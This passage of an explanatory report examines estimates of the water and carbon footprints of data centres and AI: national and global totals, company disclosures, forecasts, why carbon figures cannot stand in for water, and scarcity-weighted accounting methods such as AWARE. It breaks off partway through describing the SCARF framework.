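The on-site estimate for 2023 may also be low, or may have gone out of date quickly. Axios' *Texas power plants use more water than data centers* (2026) cites an analysis by the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, which estimated that Texas data centres directly used 8 billion gallons of water in 2024. That is nearly half the laboratory's figure for the whole country in 2023.

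| Estimate | Coverage | On-site water (billion litres a year) | Off-site water (billion litres a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | All US data centres, 2023 | 64 | 800 |
| Guidi and Dominici | 472 large US data centres | About 75 | About 225 |
| Aczel and colleagues | All data centres worldwide, 2025 | Not counted | 4,500 |
| Aczel and colleagues | AI workloads worldwide, 2025 | Not counted | Over 900 |

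#### The United Nations University report

Aczel and colleagues start from 448 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity for the world's data centres in 2025. They multiply this by world-average carbon and water intensities to get 189 million tonnes of CO2e and 4.5 trillion litres of water. They count only electricity generation, so cooling and hardware would add to these totals. The International Energy Agency puts 2025 consumption higher, at about 485 TWh, as Enlit World reported in April 2026. At the same intensities, that would mean 205 million tonnes of CO2e and 4.9 trillion litres of water.

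The report's water intensity is less certain than its electricity figure. Its totals imply 10 litres per kilowatt-hour, more than twice the highest US estimate. Hydropower and bioenergy raise the world average. The report puts Brazil's grid, which runs mainly on hydropower, at nearly three times that average, and the US grid among those 43 to 66 per cent below it. Yet nearly half of the world's data centres are in the United States. If all 448 TWh came from a grid like the American one, at 4.35 litres per kilowatt-hour, the total would be 1.9 trillion litres. The true figure probably lies between that and the report's total, and weighting the calculation by country would narrow the range. Aczel and colleagues had national intensities for the main host countries but did not use them for the headline total.

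#### The Ceres analysis

*Water Behind the Watts*, published in August 2026 by Ceres, a non-profit that works with investors, estimates that generating electricity for data centres in seven US states uses 3.4 trillion gallons (12.9 trillion litres) of freshwater a year. Those states host about half of the country's data centres. The estimate is 16 times Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's figure for the whole country and nearly three times Aczel and colleagues' figure for the whole world.

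These numbers cannot all describe the same quantity. According to the Sierra Club analysis, gas, coal and nuclear plants in Texas consumed 116 billion gallons of water in 2024 while supplying all their customers. Ceres' total for data centres alone, in seven states, is 29 times that.

The most likely explanation is that Ceres counted water withdrawals rather than consumption. Trellis' *The hidden water liability of AI data centers* describes the report as covering withdrawals. This would explain most of the difference, because US power plants withdraw roughly 14 times as much water as they consume. It would not explain all of it, because Ceres covers only half of the country's data centres, which makes its figure per data centre about 32 times the laboratory's.

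Hydropower may explain much of the rest. ESG Dive reports that California's data centres account for ten times the annual water use of Los Angeles because of the state's hydropower. *The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers* (Ren, 2026), testimony to Vermont's legislature, puts the city's supply at about 160 billion gallons a year. California's data centres would then account for about 1.6 trillion gallons, nearly half of the seven-state total.

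The estimate also rests on limited data. Latitude Media reports that only 194 of the more than 1,400 power plants in the study disclosed their water use, and that Ceres estimated the rest using standard factors for each type of plant. Ceres also allocated water by state, although electricity crosses state lines. Kirsten James, who directs Ceres' water programme, acknowledged that the analysis was not precise science but defended it as "at least directionally" right. That defence is reasonable for the claim that power plants use more water than cooling does, but the figure of 3.4 trillion gallons should not be compared with a consumption figure.

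### How much of this is AI?

Data centres also run email, banking, video streaming and company databases, so the totals above are upper limits for AI. Aczel and colleagues attribute about 20 per cent of data-centre electricity in 2025 to AI workloads. That is 93 TWh, which at their carbon and water intensities means 40 million tonnes of CO2e and more than 900 billion litres of off-site water.

The 20 per cent figure cannot safely be applied to on-site water. A site's water use depends on its cooling design and the local climate, and AI servers are disproportionately in new, large facilities with their own cooling designs. An accountant would need the WUE of the buildings where the AI servers run, but companies seldom publish it.

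The AI total is hard to reconcile with the per-response figures. Aczel and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT handles 2.5 billion prompts a day and assume that each uses 0.42 Wh, or 383 gigawatt-hours a year in total. That is only 0.4 per cent of their 93 TWh for AI, and they attribute only 10 to 20 per cent of AI's energy to training. If all three estimates are right, text prompts to the best-known chatbot account for a tiny part of AI servers' energy use. The energy left after training and these prompts would have to go to other companies' services, images and video, long answers and automated tasks, and AI built into search engines and other products.

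Another possibility is that 0.42 Wh is too low for an average prompt, since a few heavy requests can raise the average far above the typical value. The 20 per cent share could also be too high. The published data do not show which explanation is correct, but they show that a typical text prompt cannot be used to estimate the footprint of AI as a whole.

### What the companies report for a full year

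Companies' annual reports avoid the sampling problem because operators can meter their own electricity and water use. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that in 2025 Google's electricity demand rose 37 per cent, its greenhouse gas emissions 18 per cent and its water consumption 34 per cent, to 10.9 billion gallons (41 billion litres). Data centres caused most of the increase in water consumption. These totals cover the whole company, including offices and YouTube, and Google does not report AI's share separately.

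The carbon total depends heavily on the accounting method. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported scope 2 emissions for 2025 of 15.1 million tonnes under the location-based method and 2.8 million under the market-based method. Electricity-related emissions fell by 3 per cent while electricity use rose by more than a third, which makes sense only under the market-based method. Under that method, contracts for clean power remove most electricity emissions from the total, so hardware now has a large influence on it. Axios reports that manufacturing chips and servers was the main cause of the 18 per cent rise in the total.

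Google gives no figure for off-site water, but its carbon data allow a rough estimate. Its 15.1 million tonnes of carbon emissions correspond to about 44 TWh of electricity at the 2024 location-based intensity. Generating that electricity would consume 136 to 191 billion litres of water at 3.1 to 4.35 litres per kilowatt-hour, or three to five times the 41 billion litres that Google reports.

Even reported water consumption has more than one definition. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) states that the company replenished 7.7 billion gallons of water, or 78 per cent of its freshwater consumption. That implies consumption of 9.9 billion gallons of fresh water, a billion less than the total in the Axios summary. The difference is presumably reclaimed waste water or another source that does not count as fresh.

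Meta is the only one of the largest operators that publishes how much water is used to generate its electricity. According to Latitude Media, that figure was more than 20 times the water its data centres consumed directly in 2024. A ratio that high can result from low water use on site as much as from high use at power plants. Meta gave a figure of 3.7 litres per kilowatt-hour of electricity for 2023, and at that rate a ratio of 20 suggests a water usage effectiveness (WUE) of only about 0.2 litres per kilowatt-hour. Google's estimated ratio is lower mainly because Google evaporates far more water at its own sites.

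Amazon told Latitude Media that it tracks indirect water use but does not publish it because the industry has no reporting standard and the result varies widely with the assumptions. Google and Microsoft did not say whether they track it. Ben Townsend, Google's head of infrastructure and sustainability, said the company reports direct use because that is where it has operational control. That is an odd reason to leave out off-site water when the report includes scope 2 carbon, because Google has no more control over a utility's emissions than over its water use.

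### Forecasts to 2030

Aczel and colleagues expect data centres to use 945 TWh in 2030, with a carbon footprint of 399 million tonnes and a water footprint of 9.3 trillion litres. If AI's share rises to 40 per cent, AI will account for 378 TWh, 158 million tonnes and 3.7 trillion litres. Dividing the emissions by the electricity gives 422 grams per kilowatt-hour, the same as in their 2025 calculation, so the forecast assumes that the world's grids will be no cleaner in 2030 than they are now. Cleaner grids would lower emissions but not necessarily the water footprint, which depends on which low-carbon sources expand.

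The International Energy Agency's November 2026 projection for total electricity, reported by Asianet Newsable, is 1,000 TWh, close to the figure from Aczel and colleagues. The agency attributes about three-quarters of the increase, some 385 TWh, to AI facilities. That growth alone is slightly more than the total Aczel and colleagues expect AI to use. AI facilities and AI workloads overlap only in part, because an "AI facility" may also run other work and AI workloads also run in ordinary data centres.

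The Water Foundation cites projections that US data centres will use 60 to 110 billion gallons of water on site by 2030, compared with current estimates of 17 to 19 billion. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had projected that the 2023 totals could double by 2028. Its study predates much of the AI boom and, as Latitude Media notes, did not cover power plants that data centres build for themselves. Amazon has confirmed plans for 7.65 gigawatts of gas power in West Texas. Running around the clock, that capacity would generate 67 TWh a year, about one and a half times Google's estimated electricity use in 2025. Forecasts that multiply demand by a grid average will misstate both the water and carbon footprints of such a site.

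Ceres expects its seven-state figure to reach 4.1 to 7.6 trillion gallons by 2030. The growth rate may be informative, but the doubts about the starting figure also apply to the forecast.

### Is the concern about water out of proportion?

Some commentators and companies think the public worries far too much about AI's water use. *Data centers, water myths, and what the numbers really say* (Lazar, 2026) presents the concerns as often misunderstood. In *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, Mytton hoped Altman's number would end overestimates, though he also listed what it lacked.

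The per-use figures strongly support the argument that a person who avoids short text questions saves almost no water. Google's figure for a median Gemini prompt is 0.26 mL, or about five drops. Including off-site water multiplies that figure several times, but someone who sends 50 median prompts a day still accounts for at most 65 mL of water daily, or 24 litres a year.

National comparisons give a similar result. According to federal data cited by Latitude Media, Americans use 3.2 trillion gallons of water a year on lawns, and alfalfa farming in Arizona alone uses 423 billion. On Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's figures, all US data centres consumed 228 billion gallons in 2023, on site and off site, which is 7 per cent of the lawn figure and about half of the alfalfa figure. In Texas, *Water Requirements for DC White Paper*, from the University of Texas, estimates 25 billion gallons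 for data centres and their electricity in 2025, or 0.4 per cent of the state's water use.

Critics of the alarm can also point to bad numbers. People still apply the GPT-3 bottle estimate to current chatbots, readers may wrongly compare Ceres' total with consumption figures, and a world-average water intensity probably overstates the footprint of an industry concentrated in the United States. Some popular comparisons are also misleading. Aczel and colleagues compare data centres' water footprint with the minimum domestic needs of more than 600 million people in Sub-Saharan Africa, at 20 litres a day each. The arithmetic is correct, but water that evaporates from a reservoir in Brazil or a cooling tower in Virginia was never available to those people. Understatements get less attention. Google and OpenAI both published per-response figures that leave out most of the operational water, and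 newspapers reported them as the water use of a prompt.

The most obvious objection to the per-use argument is that AI use is growing. Google cut the energy used by its median prompt by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025, but its total water consumption still rose by a third in 2025. When each response takes less energy, it becomes practical to put AI into more products and give it longer tasks, which economists call a rebound effect. Google's totals do not prove that efficiency caused the growth, since the company would have expanded anyway, but they do show that a falling figure per prompt does not imply a falling total.

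Omitting off-site water matters more for companies than for users. A chatbot user's water footprint is very small with or without it, but including it could add 136 to 191 billion litres a year to the 41 billion Google already reports. An investor or regulator who sees only direct use could also overrate an operator whose cooling method shifts some water consumption to a power plant.

The comparison with farming is weakest in the places where people object to data centres. Farmers mostly irrigate with untreated water, whereas municipal systems supply 97 per cent of data centres' water, according to the Water Foundation. A new data centre can therefore compete with households for treatment capacity and pipes even if it uses far less water than nearby farms, and residents may pay through their bills to expand the water system. *A quarter of all data centres are now in water-stressed areas*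 (Rosa and Sangiorgio, 2026) maps 9,347 data centres and finds that one in four is in a region with at least one month of water scarcity a year.

James of Ceres also answers the comparison with lawns and alfalfa by pointing to the local basin. But her argument applies to Ceres's own headline figure too, because a seven-state total of 3.4 trillion gallons is no better a guide to a particular basin than a national total of 17 billion.

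## Why can a carbon figure not stand in for water?

If the water and carbon footprints of computing always rose and fell together, a company could publish one and let readers infer the other. The idea is not far-fetched, since both calculations start from the same kilowatt-hours. Li and colleagues reject it. They describe the two footprints as complementary and warn that an operator who lowers one may raise the other. The argument rests on three premises:

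1. Electricity that is low in carbon can take a lot of water to generate.
2. On a single grid, the hours and months with the lowest carbon intensity need not be those with the lowest water use.
3. A data centre can save water on site by spending more electricity on cooling, which adds to its carbon emissions.

Each premise bears on a different decision: where to run a workload, when to run it, or how to cool the building. If a premise holds, carbon is a bad guide for that decision, even if the other premises are weak.

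The formulas for operational water and carbon show what would have to stay constant for carbon to work as a proxy. Dividing one by the other cancels the computing energy and leaves:

- Litres per kilogram of CO2e = (WUE ÷ PUE + electricity water intensity) ÷ carbon intensity

When the ratio of water use to carbon emissions is stable, anyone can multiply a carbon figure by it to get a water figure. The ratio is stable when only the amount of computing changes, but it shifts with the fuel mix, the weather and the cooling equipment. How well a carbon figure can stand in for water depends on how far the ratio shifts.

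### Low-carbon grids with high water use

Li and colleagues list the PUE, WUE and electricity water intensity of Microsoft's data-centre locations. Among the eight in the United States, Texas has the lowest total water use per kilowatt-hour of computing and Washington state the highest:

- Texas: 0.25 + 1.28 × 1.287 = 1.9 litres
- Washington: 0.95 + 1.15 × 9.501 = 11.9 litres

The carbon ranking is the reverse of the water ranking. Texas generates most of its electricity from natural gas, and EIA's *Texas Electricity Profile 2024* (2025) reports 823 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, or 373 grams per kilowatt-hour. Washington relies mainly on hydropower, and EIA's *Washington Electricity Profile 2024* (2025) reports 249 pounds, or 113 grams. With each site's PUE included, a kilowatt-hour of computing emits 478 grams in Texas and 130 in Washington. Moving a workload from Texas to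 Washington would cut its carbon footprint by 73 per cent and multiply its water footprint by six.

State borders exaggerate the difference in carbon, because a data centre in Washington also draws on power plants in neighbouring states. The EPA publishes rates for larger grid regions, and these are probably a better match for the water figures too. Li and colleagues took their water intensities from World Resources Institute's *Guidance for Calculating Water Use Embedded in Purchased Electricity*, published in 2020. Elsewhere in the article they plot its factors by EPA region, so the 9.5 litres probably describes the Northwest as a whole. Pairing four of Microsoft's locations with the EPA's regional rates for 2023 gives:

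| Location | Grid carbon intensity (g CO2e/kWh) | Carbon per computing kWh (g CO2e) | Water per computing kWh (L) | Litres per kg CO2e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 336 | 430 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Iowa | 420 | 487 | 3.7 | 8 |
| Arizona | 337 | 398 | 7.5 | 19 |
| Washington | 288 | 331 | 11.9 | 36 |

Washington's carbon advantage over Texas shrinks to 23 per cent, but it still consumes six times as much water. The grids in Texas and Arizona emit almost exactly the same amount of carbon per kilowatt-hour, so their carbon figures give no indication that computing in Arizona consumes four times as much water.

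Carbon and water intensities diverge because carbon depends mostly on a plant's fuel, while water depends on its cooling and, for hydropower, on the size of the reservoir. Two studies of workload placement, *Spatio-Temporal Shifting to Reduce Carbon, Water, and Land Use Footprints* (Attenni, Moawad and colleagues, 2025) and *Wattnet* (Castrillo Melguizo, Iglesias Blanco and colleagues, 2026), list factors for each energy source. The carbon column below uses the first study's figures, which cover a plant's whole life cycle.

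| Source | Carbon (g CO2e/kWh) | Water, Attenni and colleagues (L/kWh) | Water, Castrillo Melguizo and colleagues (L/kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 820 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Gas | 490 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Nuclear | 12 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Hydropower with a reservoir | 24 | 17 | 32.8 |
| Run-of-river hydropower | 24 | 17 (one figure for all hydropower) | 0 |
| Solar | 39 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Wind | 12 | 0 | 0 |

If a utility replaces gas with nuclear power, carbon falls by 98 per cent but water use rises to between 1.8 and 4.3 times the old level, depending on the column. If it replaces coal with wind, both fall to almost zero. The two solar figures probably differ because Attenni and colleagues average several technologies, including plants that use mirrors to make steam.

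Low-carbon electricity supplies in Europe can differ widely in water use. Iglesias Blanco, Heredia and colleagues (2026), in *GreenDirector*, tracked European grids from July 2025 to June 2026. The Nordic zones emitted less than 6 grams per kilowatt-hour but consumed up to 29 litres of water, about ten times as much as the coal-dependent zones. France emitted 19 grams per kilowatt-hour, and Castrillo Melguizo and colleagues estimated its water intensity at 1.5 to 3.5 litres in 2024.

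Iglesias Blanco and colleagues also weighted each zone's water by local scarcity, which brings the Nordic figures close to zero, and compared the result with carbon. The correlation was −0.03, where 1 or −1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none. Counting plentiful Nordic water at full value therefore does not fully explain the mismatch.

Such a mismatch can have large effects when software chooses where to run computing jobs. In one simulation by Attenni and colleagues, sending short jobs to the lowest-carbon location cut carbon by about 85 per cent but raised water use by about 40 per cent.

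### How much water does a dam use?

Washington's high figure depends heavily on how much reservoir evaporation is assigned to electricity. Mekonnen and Hoekstra (2012), in *The blue water footprint of electricity from hydropower*, use the gross method, which divides a reservoir's total annual evaporation by the electricity its turbines generate. Bakken, Killingtveit and colleagues (2013), in *Water consumption from hydropower plants*, reviewed the published estimates and found this method to be the most common, but too simple and possibly biased.

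*Considering Hydrological Change in Reservoir Planning and Management* includes one objection to attributing all of a reservoir's evaporation to hydropower, which is that water already evaporated from the valley before anyone built the dam. A net method subtracts that amount. Another objection is that many reservoirs also store water for irrigation, towns or flood control, so only part of the loss should be attributed to electricity.

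Suppose a reservoir loses a billion litres a year to evaporation and its turbines generate 100 million kilowatt-hours. The gross method gives 10 litres per kilowatt-hour. If the valley lost 400 million litres a year before the dam, the net method subtracts that loss and gives 6. Assigning half of the remainder to irrigation lowers the figure to 3. In a dry year with half the output, the gross figure would double to 20 even if no more water evaporated.

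Ansorge (2021) argues in *Net consumption method does not provide helpful insights* that the net method is wrong and that nobody should use it for hydropower. One reason to doubt the method is that it subtracts the water plants used before the valley was flooded from the water the reservoir evaporates, as if both were the same resource. The plants drew mostly on soil moisture, while the reservoir evaporates river water that people downstream could have used.

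Argonne National Laboratory (2016) recommends regional water-use figures for hydropower because evaporation varies with climate. Many dams on the Columbia, Washington's main river, are run-of-river plants with little storage, so an average from large reservoirs in hot places would overstate their water use.

Washington's water figure stays above Texas's across much of this uncertainty. If the water intensity of Washington's electricity were halved, the total would still be 6.4 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing, more than three times the Texas figure. The two sites would be equal only if that intensity fell by 91 per cent, from 9.5 to 0.82 litres per kilowatt-hour. Assigning no reservoir evaporation to hydropower might lower it that far, so anyone who quotes the factor of six should say that it includes this evaporation.

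Castrillo Melguizo and colleagues point out that hydropower reservoirs lose water to evaporation whether or not the turbines are running, so a new data centre would not increase that loss. An average water intensity assigns the data centre a share of the existing loss, but it does not measure the extra loss the data centre causes.

That is a fair criticism, but the same reasoning weakens Washington's carbon figure. River flow limits how much electricity the dams can generate in a year, so other plants, including some that burn gas, may have to supply a new customer. It would be inconsistent to apply hydropower's average carbon figure to the data centre but not its average water figure.

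Nuclear plants emit far less carbon than gas plants but consume more water, which evaporates because the plants are running. Carbon is therefore a poor proxy for water use even when hydropower is excluded.

### Hours and seasons

Even on a single grid, the hours with the lowest carbon intensity may not be the best for water. Li and colleagues calculated the carbon and water intensity of Virginia's electricity over five days from 4 April 2022 and found a correlation of 0.06 between them. In a straight-line fit, carbon intensity would explain less than half a per cent of the variation in water intensity.

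This evidence is weak because it covers only five spring days in one state and leaves out cooling. The calculation also uses a fixed carbon and water value for each fuel, so it mainly reflects how Virginia's fuel mix changed that week. The low correlation shows that carbon did not help predict water, not that the two footprints conflict.

The timing of on-site water use is a more specific reason to expect conflict. Solar output peaks around midday, so an operator who wants low-carbon electricity should "follow the sun", as Li and colleagues put it. But cooling uses the most water in the heat of the day, so running the same job at night would save water.

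Which effect is larger depends on what the solar panels displace. If they replace gas plants for 30 per cent of a grid's midday supply, carbon intensity falls by 111 grams per kilowatt-hour and water intensity by 0.11 litres, based on Castrillo Melguizo and colleagues' factors for plant operation. At a PUE of 1.15, a rise of 0.13 litres in the data centre's WUE would cancel that water saving. If the panels replace reservoir hydropower instead, water intensity falls by 9.8 litres and carbon intensity stays the same.

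How much the conflict between sun and heat matters also depends on how much water the site itself uses. At Microsoft's Virginia location, on-site water is about 5 per cent of the operational total, so even doubling it on a hot afternoon would add only 5 per cent to that total. In Arizona the share is 22 per cent averaged over the year, and presumably higher in summer. The conflict is therefore serious for a desert site with cooling towers but minor for many others.

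Carbon and water footprints can fall together. At a computing site in Spain, Iglesias Blanco and colleagues found that the carbon intensity of the electricity ranged from 61 grams around midday to 122 in the evening, and that its water impact was also lowest around midday, when solar power was displacing both hydropower and fossil fuels. Moving computing work to midday would therefore have reduced both footprints, at least for electricity, which is all the study covers. Part of the water saving is only an accounting effect, though, because water kept evaporating from the reservoirs at midday.

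Castrillo Melguizo and colleagues report that hydropower in Spain peaks in spring, when carbon intensity is low but water intensity is highest. Both are reliably low only in early summer. Later in the summer, water intensity drops to its lowest, but there is less wind, gas plants run more and carbon intensity rises.

*ThirstyFLOPS* (2025), a study of four supercomputers, also found that monthly carbon and water intensities sometimes moved together and sometimes in opposite directions. Total water intensity was high in summer because the machines needed more cooling. At Marconi, in Italy, carbon and water intensities moved in opposite directions over the summer.

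The evidence shows that the relationship between carbon and water use changes in strength, and even direction, with place and season, so it does not support a general rule that low-carbon hours use more water. A carbon figure still cannot stand in for water, because an operator would have to measure water first to learn which relationship applied.

### Cooling that trades water for electricity

For cooling, the conflict follows directly from the formulas, as two designs for the same data centre show with illustrative figures. An evaporative cooling design has a PUE of 1.15 and a WUE of 0.9 litres per kilowatt-hour. A design with dry coolers, which blow air over closed pipes, has a PUE of 1.35 and a WUE of 0.05, for humidity control and other minor uses.

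On any grid that emits carbon, the dry design emits 17 per cent more because it uses 1.35 kilowatt-hours of electricity for each kilowatt-hour of computing, instead of 1.15. At the US average of 350 grams per kilowatt-hour, it emits 473 grams for each kilowatt-hour of computing instead of 403.

Dry cooling saves 0.85 litres of water on site but uses an extra 0.20 kilowatt-hours of electricity. It therefore reduces total water use only where generating a kilowatt-hour takes less than 4.25 litres (0.85 ÷ 0.20).

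| Electricity water intensity (L/kWh) | Total water, evaporative (L per computing kWh) | Total water, dry (L per computing kWh) | Effect of choosing dry cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.29 (Texas) | 2.38 | 1.79 | 25% less water |
| 3.14 (lower US estimate) | 4.51 | 4.29 | 5% less |
| 4.35 (higher US estimate) | 5.90 | 5.92 | Almost no difference |
| 9.5 (Washington) | 11.83 | 12.88 | 9% more |

The two published averages for US electricity fall on either side of the threshold. Dry cooling saves a little water overall at 3.14 litres and none at 4.35 litres. An operator would need a regional figure to determine whether dry cooling would save water at a particular site.

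The threshold also depends on the assumed energy penalty. If dry cooling raised PUE by 0.10 instead of 0.20, it would save water on any grid that uses less than 8.5 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, which includes most of those in Li and colleagues' table. Climate affects the penalty. Microsoft projected almost no on-site water use for sites then under construction in Finland and India, but a PUE of 1.12 in Finland and 1.43 in India.

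Newer cooling equipment may ease the trade-off between water and energy use. The Green Software Foundation's *Watersheds and Workloads* notes that immersion and advanced liquid cooling sometimes reduce both, though few existing data centres have adopted them and conversion can be expensive.

An operator judged only on carbon would always choose the evaporative design. That would also minimise total water consumption in Washington, but in Texas it would consume a third more water than the dry design. Even where the totals are almost equal, as at 4.35 litres, the evaporative design takes 0.85 litres more from the local supply for each kilowatt-hour of computing, while the dry design shifts that consumption to power plants, possibly in another river basin. Whether the shift is worthwhile depends on how scarce water is in each place, which neither the carbon figure nor the total in litres measures.

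### When carbon is a good enough guide

Much of what developers do to cut emissions also saves water. Bahi and colleagues point out that this is because carbon emissions and much of the water footprint scale with electricity use. If a developer switches to a smaller model on the same servers, operational water and carbon fall by the same percentage, so a separate water figure would not change the choice.

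When a carbon figure does track water use, it does so because both depend on energy use, which carbon measures only indirectly. A company's carbon footprint can also fall because it moved to another grid or, under market-based accounting, because it bought certificates, and neither change necessarily saves water. The effect of location can easily outweigh gains in efficiency. A developer who moved a workload from Texas to Washington would have to cut its computing energy by 84 per cent to keep water consumption level.

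Reducing the building's energy use is a less reliable way to save water than reducing the energy used for computing. Replacing the dry cooling design with the evaporative one lowers the data centre's total electricity use by 15 per cent but, on the Texas grid, raises its total water use by a third.

Wind turbines and solar panels use little water, so replacing coal with them shrinks both carbon and water footprints. A company that builds its power supply around them faces little conflict between the two. Castrillo Melguizo and colleagues reach the same conclusion for Europe. They add that a grid relying on these sources needs storage, often pumped hydropower, and that almost no information exists on how much water it consumes.

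Grids with the same low carbon intensity can consume very different amounts of water, depending on their power source. A grid at 20 grams per kilowatt-hour might consume almost no water if it runs on wind, about 2 litres per kilowatt-hour if it runs on nuclear power, or more than 20 litres if it runs on hydropower from large reservoirs. As grids move away from fossil fuels, their carbon intensities will become more similar, but their water use may still differ widely, so a carbon figure could become an even worse guide to water than it is now.

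A carbon figure is adequate for comparing the water use of different versions of a model, or different ways of running it, on the same equipment at the same site under similar weather and grid conditions. Converting kilograms of carbon into litres of water still requires one water measurement from that site. When wind replaces coal, the carbon figure correctly shows that water use falls, but not by how much. Carbon is an unreliable guide to water use when comparing locations, shifting work between hours or seasons, or choosing a cooling system, which are the decisions that give an operator the most control over water use.

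## How can an account show that water is scarcer in some places?

When an operator installs dry coolers, water consumption shifts from the local supply to a distant power plant. The total in litres is not enough to judge whether this helps, so the account also needs a measure of how scarce water is in each basin.

Weighting litres by scarcity can change how an industry's water footprint is divided between regions and between on-site and off-site use. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* cites a US estimate in which the West and Southwest have about 20 per cent of the servers but about 70 per cent of the scarcity-weighted footprint. On-site water makes up more than 40 per cent of that weighted footprint, but only 7 per cent of the unweighted litres in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimate for 2023. The two estimates differ in date and method, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests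 that data centres tend to draw on drier basins than the power plants that supply them.

According to the Water Foundation, two-thirds of new US data-centre construction since 2022 has been in areas of high water stress, because developers put cheap land and energy first. Rosa and Sangiorgio's figure is one in four, but they counted data centres worldwide and used a different threshold. In California, planned sites are spreading into the Central and Imperial Valleys, which depend on overused groundwater and strained rivers (Becker, 2026, *Data centers are guzzling California's water. We have no idea how much*).

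### From litres to a scarcity factor

The simplest method reports the volume of water unadjusted and describes the location separately. *Complementary strengths of water footprint and life cycle assessments* (Berger, Gerbens-Leenes and colleagues, 2025) explains how this works in Water Footprint Assessment, a method from water management. The analyst records how much water an activity consumes, where and when, then asks whether the basin is short of water and whether the activity uses more than a reasonable benchmark for its kind.

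A second method multiplies the volume by *water stress*, the ratio of water demand to available supply in the basin. A million litres consumed counts as 800,000 at a stress of 0.8 and as 100,000 at a stress of 0.1. However, this ratio does not show absolute amounts. If users need half the supply in both a wet basin and a near-desert, both have a stress of 0.5, although far less water is left in the near-desert.

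Life cycle assessment (LCA) now mostly uses a third method, AWARE (Available WAter REmaining), which an international working group published in 2018. For each basin and month, it takes the available water, subtracts what people consume and what river ecosystems need, and divides the remainder by the basin's area. The scarcity factor compares the result with the world average, 13.6 litres per square metre per month:

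- AWARE factor = world average of water remaining per square metre ÷ water remaining per square metre in the basin

If a basin has a tenth of the average amount of water left, each litre consumed there counts as 10 litres. The method limits factors to between 0.1 and 100, and a basin where demand equals or exceeds supply gets 100. Three invented basins show how the two weightings can disagree. For simplicity, both weightings use the same demand.

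| Basin | Supply (L per m² per month) | Demand (L per m² per month) | Stress ratio | Water remaining (L per m² per month) | AWARE factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet, half used | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 1.4 |
| Dry, half used | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 13.6 |
| Wet, mostly used | 20 | 18 | 0.9 | 2 | 6.8 |

By stress ratio, the third basin is the worst place for a data centre. By AWARE, the second is twice as bad.

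A factor of 1 is the reference point, but it is far from typical. *Environmental Assessment of Ultra-High-Performance Concrete Using Carbon, Material, and Water Footprint* gives a factor of 1.36 for Germany and a world average of about 43. The average is so high because people consume a lot of water, mainly for irrigation, in places where little remains.

ISO 14046, the international standard for water footprints, requires the analyst to assess the local significance of the water volume, as Iglesias Blanco and colleagues explain. A volume alone does not count as a water footprint. Multiplying litres by AWARE factors gives what LCA practitioners call a *water scarcity footprint*. Most of the "water footprints" that AI companies publish are plain volumes and would not qualify under ISO 14046.

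Yearly scarcity factors can be as misleading as yearly water volumes. Iglesias Blanco and colleagues found that the AWARE factors for computing sites in Spain and Turkey differ more than tenfold between winter and summer. In northern Italy the factor rises to about 15 in July and August, while at French, British, German and Dutch sites it stays below 5 all year.

The factors also change when hydrologists update their data. Seitfudem, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *The updated and improved method for water scarcity impact assessment in LCA*, recalculated them for 9,406 basins. More than half of the world's water consumption occurs where the factor changed by over 10 per cent, and corrections for some unusual basins, such as river deltas, changed it a hundredfold. A company that switches to the new version could therefore report a different scarcity footprint even if its water use hasn't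 changed, so it should state which version it used.

### Should volume and scarcity be one number?

Arjen Hoekstra and colleagues introduced the water footprint in 2002 as a volume of water. When life cycle researchers later proposed multiplying that volume by a water stress index, Hoekstra, Gerbens-Leenes and van der Meer objected in *Reply to Pfister and Hellweg* that the proposal ignored the footprint's established role in managing water resources. The two sides have exchanged replies since.

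Vanham and Mekonnen (2021) tested the objection in *The scarcity-weighted water footprint provides unreliable water sustainability scoring*. They divided the world's irrigated wheat land into 248,654 map cells and called a cell sustainable if its water stress was no higher than 1 and its wheat needed no more water per tonne than a global benchmark. They then ranked all the cells by water volume multiplied by water stress. Of the cells that scored at least as well as the worst-scoring sustainable cell, 59 per cent were unsustainable.

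In one of their examples, the first cell uses 152 cubic metres of river water and groundwater per tonne at a stress of 0.98, for a score of about 150. The second uses 103 cubic metres at a stress of 1.14, for a score of about 118. The second gets the better score even though its basin is overdrawn. Vanham and Mekonnen conclude that stress and efficiency should be kept separate.

The example depends heavily on the pass mark. Wheat in the second cell takes a third less water per tonne from a basin that is only 16 per cent more stressed, so it can reasonably do better on a score meant to estimate harm per tonne. The test also used a simple stress ratio, whereas AWARE would give the second cell the maximum factor of 100. That cell would then score worse unless the first cell's factor was above 68, which it quite possibly would be, because only 2 per cent of the first basin's supply is left.

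A better argument for separation is that a low scarcity factor can hide waste. A data centre with very poor water usage effectiveness (WUE) will still get a good weighted score in a wet basin, and its operator could probably fix the cooling more easily than move the building.

In response, a *Letter to the editor* from life cycle researchers called the quarrel unproductive. *Understanding the LCA and ISO water footprint* (2017) says the two camps' methods are broadly similar and differ in how they communicate the result. Berger and colleagues, eight researchers from each camp, then spent two years working out when each method is useful. They recommend volumes for questions about efficiency and how much water an activity takes. They consider weighted figures more useful for long supply chains, but want LCA studies to report volumes as well.

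Their test case was a sofa with only six materials, but producing it consumed water in 39 countries and hundreds of basins. They managed to assess volume and scarcity separately for only one material from one country, cotton from China.

Even a large data-centre operator could list the litres, month and water stress for each site, so it has little excuse for publishing only a total. An AI server's supply chain looks harder to list this way, like the sofa's, so a weighted figure is the practical choice there. Chip makers would first have to publish how many litres they use.

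Berger and colleagues point out that LCA normally assumes the activity is too small to change the basin's scarcity. One chatbot response meets that condition, but a large data-centre campus in a small basin may not. If it does not, the analyst needs factors designed for large changes, because the campus itself makes the remaining water scarcer.

### SCARF

Wu, Hua and Ding (2025), in *Not All Water Consumption Is Equal*, adapted stress weighting to computing. Their framework, SCARF (Stress-Corrected Assessment of Water Resource Footprint), has four steps:

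1. Calculate on-site and off-site water from the computing energy, WUE, PUE and electricity water intensity.
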